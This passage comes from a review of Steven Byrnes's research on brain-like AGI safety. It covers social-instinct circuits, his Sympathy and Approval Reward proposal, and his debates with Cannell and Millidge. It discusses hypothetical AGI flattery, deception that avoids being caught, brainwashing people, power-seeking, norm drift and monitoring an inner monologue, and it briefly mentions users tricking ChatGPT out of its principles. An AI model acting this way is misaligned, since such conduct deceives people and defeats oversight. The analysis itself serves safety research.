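The claim with the strongest experimental support is that small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can produce innate social behaviour. Byrnes thinks rodent studies have clearly established this. He cites a 2023 review by Mei and colleagues of how the hypothalamus controls such behaviour, and a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues on a hypothalamic circuit related to loneliness.

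Byrnes cites two experiments on helping that bear on whether rodents have anything like the compassion / spite circuit. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats in a T-shaped maze would choose the arm that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would release others from restraints, but only if they felt friendly towards them. Both results suggest that rats can help flexibly, in pursuit of a goal, and not only through fixed behaviours such as grooming. They don't show that the helpers used an echo of the other rat's feelings, because, as Byrnes points out, a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. Rats might also have compassion without spite, since Byrnes found no evidence either way on whether they go out of their way to hurt rats they hate.

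In humans, the specific circuits remain conjecture. The hypothalamus is hard to image with brain scanners because it is small and deep. Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the assessors, and feels "pretty good" about the role of attention. He calls his examples of particular social instincts much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

Byrnes suggests an experiment in which researchers could take one of the crude detectors, such as the one for faces, trace which cell groups it connects to, and test each one for the "another person" signal. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups, and Byrnes reports that nobody has measured most of them. He hopes that a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain will arrive within years. The diagram would help less if human social instincts differ from those of rodents in important ways, and Byrnes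 suspects that the necessary experiments would be impossible in people.

### Objections to copying people

The most obvious objection is that human instincts produce cruelty as well as kindness, and in Byrnes's theory both come from the same circuit. He proposes holding the friend-or-enemy variable constant so that everyone always counts as a friend. He doesn't think an AGI would need spite to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough. But the circuit uses the system's own feelings to recognise those of others, so an AGI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it. Byrnes thinks it might need to feel a little spite, perhaps only during training.

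Envy may be harder to remove. Byrnes used it as his main example of a social instinct in the first version of post 13, but now suspects that it isn't one. A child who sees another child with a juice box is reminded of juice but can't have any, and an empty shop shelf can cause much the same frustration. If he is right, designers couldn't remove envy by leaving out a social drive, because envy would come from wanting things in general.

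An AGI would also have a very different upbringing from a human. It might have no body, it wouldn't grow up at human speed, and it could modify itself. Byrnes agrees that the same drives could then produce a different adult, which is one of his reasons for wanting to understand the drives before anyone adapts them. He also worries that adult social emotions may develop only after a huge number of live conversations, which would be slow and expensive to provide. Developers could raise the system in virtual reality, but it might then regard the simulation as the real world, and Byrnes has no solution to this problem.

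Another reader worried that human sympathy depends on similarity. People care a lot about other people, less about apes, and hardly at all about microbes, so an AGI with the same instincts might care mainly about other AGIs. Byrnes doubts that sympathy works this way. Dogs can be nice to humans and goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs, and he thinks people like elephants because of their faces and the way they move. In his view, sympathy depends on which things set off the crude detectors, and programmers could choose those things. He thinks it would be straightforward to build an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

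This is a good reply about the starting point, but learning can shift sympathy far from it. People start caring about bees because their friends do, and they stop paying attention to suffering when it is unpleasant to think about. An AGI could similarly come to ignore people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes found the objection about power the hardest to settle, and he argues both sides in the notes. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable, so this kind of shame wouldn't hold it back. If it still wanted people to admire it, it could brainwash them. But Byrnes also notices that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and that annoying people by disagreeing with them hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he cares about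 living up to his idea of himself as honest. People can also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, and they can't manipulate a cartoon character into thinking better of them.

Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mostly of one man's introspection, along with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who Byrnes thinks stayed "pretty sane and humble" through 30 years of great but not absolute power. Others have been willing to trust particular people. In 2018 Yudkowsky was willing to give Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back.

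The last objection is that an assessor may stop working as the concepts it relies on change. A reader of post 13 pointed out that parents go on loving their children as they grow up, so the parents' assessors must keep learning. Byrnes isn't sure this is a problem, because adults can still understand memories from decades ago, which suggests that their basic concepts stay fairly stable. If concepts do drift, he doubts that an assessor could correct itself. It might learn from its own confident guesses as if they were correct, but it could then gradually come to respond to noise.

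The 2024 account has a better solution for feelings, because a person's own body keeps supplying correct answers throughout life. An AGI would have this source of answers only if it had feelings that resembled human ones.

### What the 2026 notes propose

In the notes, Byrnes imagines that someone has already built a powerful brain-like AGI that pursues its goals with no concern for people. Other groups are probably at most a year or two behind, and the AGI's programmers have asked him what reward function to write.

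Byrnes would give the system two drives, which correspond to the two effects of the circuit in Zoe's case. "Sympathy Reward" makes the system want people to be happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it want people to be pleased with it in particular. Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because a powerful AGI could maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this, since in people it develops into pride, respect for others' wishes and a sense of what kind of person one is.

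Byrnes reasons that there should be a strength of sympathy that works, somewhere between too weak to matter and so strong that it overwhelms everything else. He doesn't know how to find it, and he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

To build these drives, the programmers would first need to identify the AGI's concepts of human feelings. They could give it similar feelings of its own and copy the brain's method, or let it watch a lot of YouTube and then search its world-model for the concepts. Byrnes leans towards the second option. That option weakens one of the main attractions of the social-instinct route, because people would again have to find and label entries in a learned world-model. Feelings should be easier to find than "human flourishing", because they are simpler concepts and there are fewer of them. But Byrnes says nobody has a complete model of human emotions to guide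 the search, and he hasn't decided whether the AGI's reactions should keep updating afterwards.

Next, the AGI would have to apply these concepts to people. Ordinary face and speech recognition software could replace the brainstem's detectors and direct the AGI's attention, and the AGI would also get some reward for paying attention to people. Watching videos could then train its sympathy, but approval would require live conversation, in which someone sets a problem, the AGI solves it and the person says "great!" The programmers could choose whose approval counted. Byrnes contrasts them with parents, who can't stop their teenagers from admiring the wrong people.

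An AGI trained like this might learn to flatter. Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react directly to how the AGI comes across. He would therefore rather start from something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. In his analogy, a man who loves wine comes to admire other people who love wine, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. An AGI that hated confusion and loved understanding things might similarly come to admire people who work out the truth and share it, and take pride in doing the same.

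Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website, work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous superintelligence, and discuss the options with people. He acknowledges that its temperament is a lot like his own. Building this AGI is his favourite plan, although he writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". He doubts that people would believe the AGI in time, even if it reached the right answer.

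One commenter questioned whether nerds are driven by a love of truth, and suspected that an unconscious pursuit of status determines what they argue about. Byrnes replied that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to despise them for it. Such cases show that pride can outweigh the desire for status, but not how often it does. The plan requires an AGI in which pride reliably outweighs that desire.

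*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's principles need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually encounters. It concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its principles allow. Byrnes has the same worry about his own proposal, since an AGI that respected social norms could slowly shift them until they permitted the heroin drips. He hopes that an AGI that cared about those norms would notice the drift and object.

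Byrnes's likely next project is to compare his theory with the large body of research on personality. He believes that people differ in personality because their innate drives differ in strength. If so, that research could show what happens when a particular drive is stronger or weaker, which is the kind of evidence his modest argument needs.

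## Where Byrnes and the critics disagree

### Where human values come from

Byrnes studies the hypothalamus because he thinks innate drives strongly affect what people come to want. Two writers who accept much of his account of the brain think he overrates those drives. Jacob Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience, thinks a few simple drives are enough. Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks the values worth giving to an AI come mostly from culture.

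In 2015 Cannell described the brain as a "universal learning machine", in which one powerful algorithm learns language, physics and social life. The opposite view, evolved modularity, whose best-known defenders include the psychologists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, holds that evolution built a separate innate algorithm for each. Byrnes applies Cannell's idea to the cortex and modularity to the hypothalamus and brainstem, so he and Cannell differ mainly over how much evolution built into those older parts.

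Byrnes and Cannell also argued about landscape paintings. In surveys across many countries, people favour pictures with water, trees and animals, and some evolutionary psychologists attribute this to an innate taste for good habitats. Byrnes thinks they are probably right, since an animal can't learn by trial and error which places to avoid if the first error kills it. But he doubts that people have an innate tree detector, which would be a lot to build from 25,000 genes. He proposes a simpler calculation on visual input that tends to give good habitats a higher score. Cannell put more weight on information, because a river view keeps changing with the light and the weather. Byrnes replied that a view someone has had for three years gives them almost no information. Neither theory predicts which pictures people will hang on their walls, so more surveys wouldn't help settle the disagreement.

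The disagreement about status matters more for safety. Cannell thinks infants learn mainly by predicting what they will sense and by seeking information and "empowerment", which means having many future options. In his account, a baby learns to control its limbs because they affect what happens to it. Its parents' beliefs also affect what happens to it, so the same learning signal would lead it to influence those beliefs, and it would come to want status without an innate drive. Byrnes objects that infants can't work out which actions will keep their options open. He thinks humans evolved rough substitutes, such as a fear of heights, and that a status drive is one of them.

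Byrnes guesses that Cannell expects about five innate social reactions, while he himself expects thirty. Their views may be closer than that, because Cannell found it reasonable that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. One test would be to raise simulated agents with only curiosity and empowerment as drives and see whether they come to want approval even when it brings them nothing.

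Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, is closer to Byrnes's view. He proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex, and he returned to the idea in Asterisk. He now cites Byrnes, but he made the proposal before Byrnes began working on AI safety.

Millidge argues that because people in rich countries are seldom hungry or cold, innate rewards are too sparse to guide most of their decisions. Instead, they ask themselves what they *should* do, and answer with concepts they have absorbed from their culture. Praise and blame attach rewards to those concepts. This would explain why people's values conflict, and why a conversation or a book can change them. It also suggests that an AI trained on human writing will acquire much the same concepts, though its designers would still have to make it care about them.

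As evidence, Millidge pointed out in 2023 that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that OpenAI had trained it on that comparison, and thought it had generalised from a broader political attitude, as people do. He acknowledged that users could still trick ChatGPT into dropping its principles.

Byrnes replied that impressing one's friends is as much a basic reward as eating. Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding, but said that culture determines what earns it. Byrnes accepted a version of this. He said that his social drives and circumstances had taught him to value integrity, and that he now felt some pull towards it even when nobody could catch him. He also objected to Millidge's emphasis on language, because people can value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts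 in general. They still disagree, mostly about whether researchers should study the drives or the concepts.

People who share a culture but have different drives could show how much each contributes. The nearest natural example is high-functioning sociopaths, who learn the same moral concepts as everyone else and can use them skilfully but, according to Byrnes, lack normal social instincts. Evidently, knowing the concepts isn't enough to make someone care about them. This supports Byrnes on the source of moral motivation, though culture could still supply most of its content.

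More fundamentally, defenders of evolved modularity reject Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* applies the term to any machine-learning algorithm that starts with random settings, however complicated its design, and to any memory that starts empty. One reader of the 2021 post argued that evolution had fixed the broad wiring of the visual cortex, which amounts to a built-in assumption about the world. Byrnes can accept that, since his claim is about the cortex's content, not its wiring.

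One piece of evidence for learning from scratch is that the cortex has a broadly similar structure in regions that handle vision, language, mathematics and movement. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle based a theory on this similarity in the 1970s. Byrnes compares the differences between regions to settings of a learning algorithm, but a modularist could equally read them as signs of innate specialisation. Stronger evidence against Byrnes would be a cortical circuit that responded to something specific, such as a person, before experience could have taught it to. Finding the circuit at birth wouldn't quite be enough, because some learning may happen in the womb. An innate circuit of this kind would also make the symbol grounding problem much easier.

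### Whether AGI will resemble the brain

Byrnes told Millidge that he would probably agree with him and stop studying the hypothalamus if he expected language models trained with human feedback to become AGI. The value of Byrnes's main project therefore depends heavily on which kind of AI arrives first.

In public, Byrnes usually says that brain-like AGI is one plausible design among several and that someone should prepare for it. In 2022 he called this a "polite diplomatic cop-out". He actually expected researchers on broadly brain-like paths to succeed, and everyone else to fail or gradually adopt similar methods. He argues that there may be only one practical way to build a general learner, since engineers have already reinvented methods that the brain seems to use, including temporal difference learning and feedback control. The success of neural networks is weaker evidence, because their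 designers took the idea from the brain. Byrnes applies this argument only to the learning algorithm, which he thinks could develop very different goals under different reward functions.

Cannell is even more confident than Byrnes that AGI will be brain-like, but he sees today's deep learning as much closer to the brain. He put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75 per cent, assuming that ideas come quickly once enough groups have the hardware. Byrnes doubted this assumption. His example was belief propagation, a method for reasoning about probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes could see no obvious reason why nobody had published it twenty years earlier.

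In the January 2026 revision of the series, Byrnes maintains that language models are not AGI. He had explained to Millidge, as part of his reasoning, that people keep learning by trial and error throughout their lives, whereas a language model does most of its learning before anyone uses it. His working assumption was that these models would level off before they became an existential danger, and that researchers would then turn to systems that keep learning as they work. In *Adam Marblestone*, Patel raises the related puzzle of why language models have only a small fraction of human abilities when developers give them far more data than any person gets.

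Even if present models fall short of AGI, they could keep improving until they reach it, so Byrnes's case also depends on their progress reaching a plateau first. Success in mathematics counts against a plateau, but mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a program can check a proof, which lets developers reward a model for every correct one. Long, open-ended work such as research seldom gives such a clear signal, and a person who does it for months keeps learning along the way. Progress on that kind of work would be stronger evidence against Byrnes's view.

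Byrnes argued to Kosoy that real discovery requires exploration in pursuit of a goal. That doesn't rule out language models, because developers can train them by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation. His point about continual learning is harder to answer. Researchers could test it by giving a model an unfamiliar job for several months without retraining it, and seeing whether notes and memory tools could replace the learning a new employee does.

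Millidge doubted that he and Byrnes were imagining such different systems. He expected an AGI to have a world-model built around a language model, perhaps with vision and other senses added, and to be trained by reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks. He thought that almost any future design would include a language model, since powerful ones already exist, and that designers could then attach the system's motives to concepts it had learned from human language.

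Byrnes argues that language models' current lead doesn't show that brain-like AGI is far away. Language models are a recent invention, and an approach that hardly anyone pursues today could attract billions of dollars within five or ten years.

Some of Byrnes's safety concerns would apply even if language models reached AGI first. According to a summary posted with *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he thinks sufficiently capable reinforcement learners that care about future outcomes are likely to seek power and resources, whatever their final goals. More reinforcement learning could move language models in that direction.

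### Which route is better

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes compares controlled AGI with social-instinct AGI and warns that the comparison is less well thought out than the earlier posts. Neither route lets designers predict an AGI's adult goals with confidence. Social-instinct AGI has an imperfect precedent in humans. Designers of a controlled AGI know what goal they are aiming for, but they have no example of a mind that acquired its goals that way.

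Alignment researchers often ask separately whether a goal is good and whether they can get a system to adopt it. Byrnes thinks this is a mistake, because the system will end up with a goal slightly different from the intended one. The two routes should therefore be judged partly by whether that slightly different goal would be acceptable.

Cannell suggests an AGI that tries to maximise humanity's empowerment, since people need options whatever they eventually want. Byrnes objects that people also want to use their options on things like fun and friendship, and that such an AGI might try to stop them. He says it might replace friendship with automatic contracts that coordinated people better, and remove their desire for friends. Cannell replies that designers could set a date, such as 2048, after which the AGI would no longer care how people used their power. They could also give it a model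 of people's short-term wishes and limit how far it could change them. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would solve the specific problem he raised, but he would rather have an AGI that valued human flourishing and treated empowerment as a means to it.

The danger of getting an AI's values slightly wrong also depends on how much error is tolerable. Millidge describes three possibilities. In the first, an AI can have somewhat different values from people and still cooperate with them. In the second, small differences lead it to seek power, so developers have to monitor it closely and limit its abilities. In the third, any mismatch is fatal, and he thinks alignment is hopeless in that case because even two people never have exactly the same concepts. He takes the behaviour of language models as weak evidence for one of the first two, but notes that they are not yet full agents.

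Controlled AGI would probably fail less harmfully on a limited job. A system whose only goal is to design a solar cell, and which misunderstands part of the task, may just produce a bad solar cell. That advantage disappears if its goal covers the whole future. A social-instinct AGI might then be safer, because human motives include respect for other people's wishes as well as a desire for good outcomes. But copying only some of those motives could be worse than copying none, since sympathy without that respect could lead the AGI to put people on heroin drips, as in Byrnes's example.

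Engineers are also closer to being able to try controlled AGI. Researchers can already find and alter some concepts in language models, but nobody has identified the circuits behind human social instincts. Cannell expects existing neuroscience to help with those circuits about as much as it helped deep learning. He would do much of the work by testing artificial agents in simulations. Byrnes thinks most of the published research on morality and social behaviour doesn't answer his questions.

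The routes can be combined. Cannell suggests using interpretability tools to find an AI's learned models of other agents and their values, then building those parts into the motivation of the next AI. He also proposes that people monitor the AI's inner monologue. Byrnes likes both ideas and adds that designers could try to make the AI think in words as far as possible, but he doesn't think either idea guarantees safety. He says his own inner monologue is full of made-up terms that mean nothing to anyone else. Byrnes's 2026 proposal also combines the routes, since it may attach social drives to concepts that programmers have found in the world-model.

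Byrnes has moved towards social instincts since 2021, when they were one of six problems and he was most excited about reading and steering an AGI's thoughts. In the second half of 2022, he spent about 45 per cent of his substantive working time on them, partly because he believed nobody else was working on that particular puzzle. In 2023 he still called a controlled-AGI plan the least bad one he knew, and in his plans for 2025 he was still considering both routes. By 2026 his favourite plan relied on sympathy and the desire for approval, though he still expected it to fail.

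### Whether publishing the neuroscience is dangerous

A detailed account of how the brain learns could help someone build the dangerous system that Byrnes wants to prevent. Byrnes doesn't discuss this risk in the August 2021 post. He proposes to study the parts of the brain that learn and the signals that steer them, and asks readers for advice. In the comments, he notes that many people were already trying to build AGI with algorithms like those of the cortex.

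In a separate exchange with Cannell, Byrnes argued that if researchers understood the cortex first, they would know how to build an AGI but not how to give it anything like human compassion. He therefore favours studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, which get far less attention.

By the end of 2022, Byrnes was distinguishing more clearly between details of the learning algorithm, such as its architecture and how it updates its model, which would help people build more capable AI, and the contents of the reward function, which mostly would not. When a reader asked whether publishing his work on social instincts would produce more socially skilled AI, he answered that high-functioning sociopaths can be very good at dealing with people, sometimes better than average, without normal social instincts. An AGI could likewise learn to manipulate people whether or not it cared about them, just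 as someone can learn how a car engine works and use that knowledge to control it without having any feelings for the engine.

This is a good argument about social instincts, but it doesn't cover every part of a reward function. Byrnes makes an exception for curiosity, which probably makes a system more capable. Marblestone's view suggests there could be many more exceptions. Patel summarises that view as saying that the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions, not its architecture. If people learn so much from so little data because of specific innate signals, publishing those signals could speed up AGI considerably, which is a particular concern for Byrnes's newer programme on reward function design.

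Byrnes also recognises that he may be unable to explain social instincts without describing the learning algorithm in detail. He thinks this is unlikely, but said that if it happened, he would publish as much as he safely could. In 2022 he declined to argue with Cannell about how closely deep learning resembles the brain, because he considered the question slightly relevant to safety and extremely relevant to capabilities. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes one of his most important assumptions hard for critics to examine.

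The same reader also worried about suffering. A careless developer might take a published account of social instincts, assume it was all an AI needed, and build a system that cared about people in a badly distorted way. An AI indifferent to people might kill them, but one with distorted feelings about them might keep them alive in misery, an outcome the reader called "super-hell".

Byrnes replied that developers are unlikely to produce an AGI with completely random goals in any case, because they will try obvious methods that give it motives with some vague, distorted relation to human values. If so, better knowledge would give them more control and reduce the danger. He expected publication to lower the risk of extreme suffering on balance, but said the considerations were hard to quantify and that reasonable people could disagree. He offered to share his notes on these considerations privately.

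His reply depends on what careless developers would do without his work. If they would otherwise build an AI that was indifferent to people, publication could make the worst outcomes more likely. His later theory makes the reader's worry more specific, because a developer who copied the compassion / spite circuit but got the friend-or-enemy variable wrong would build an AI that enjoyed suffering. Byrnes proposes holding that variable constant, but someone would have to show that it stays constant while the AGI learns.
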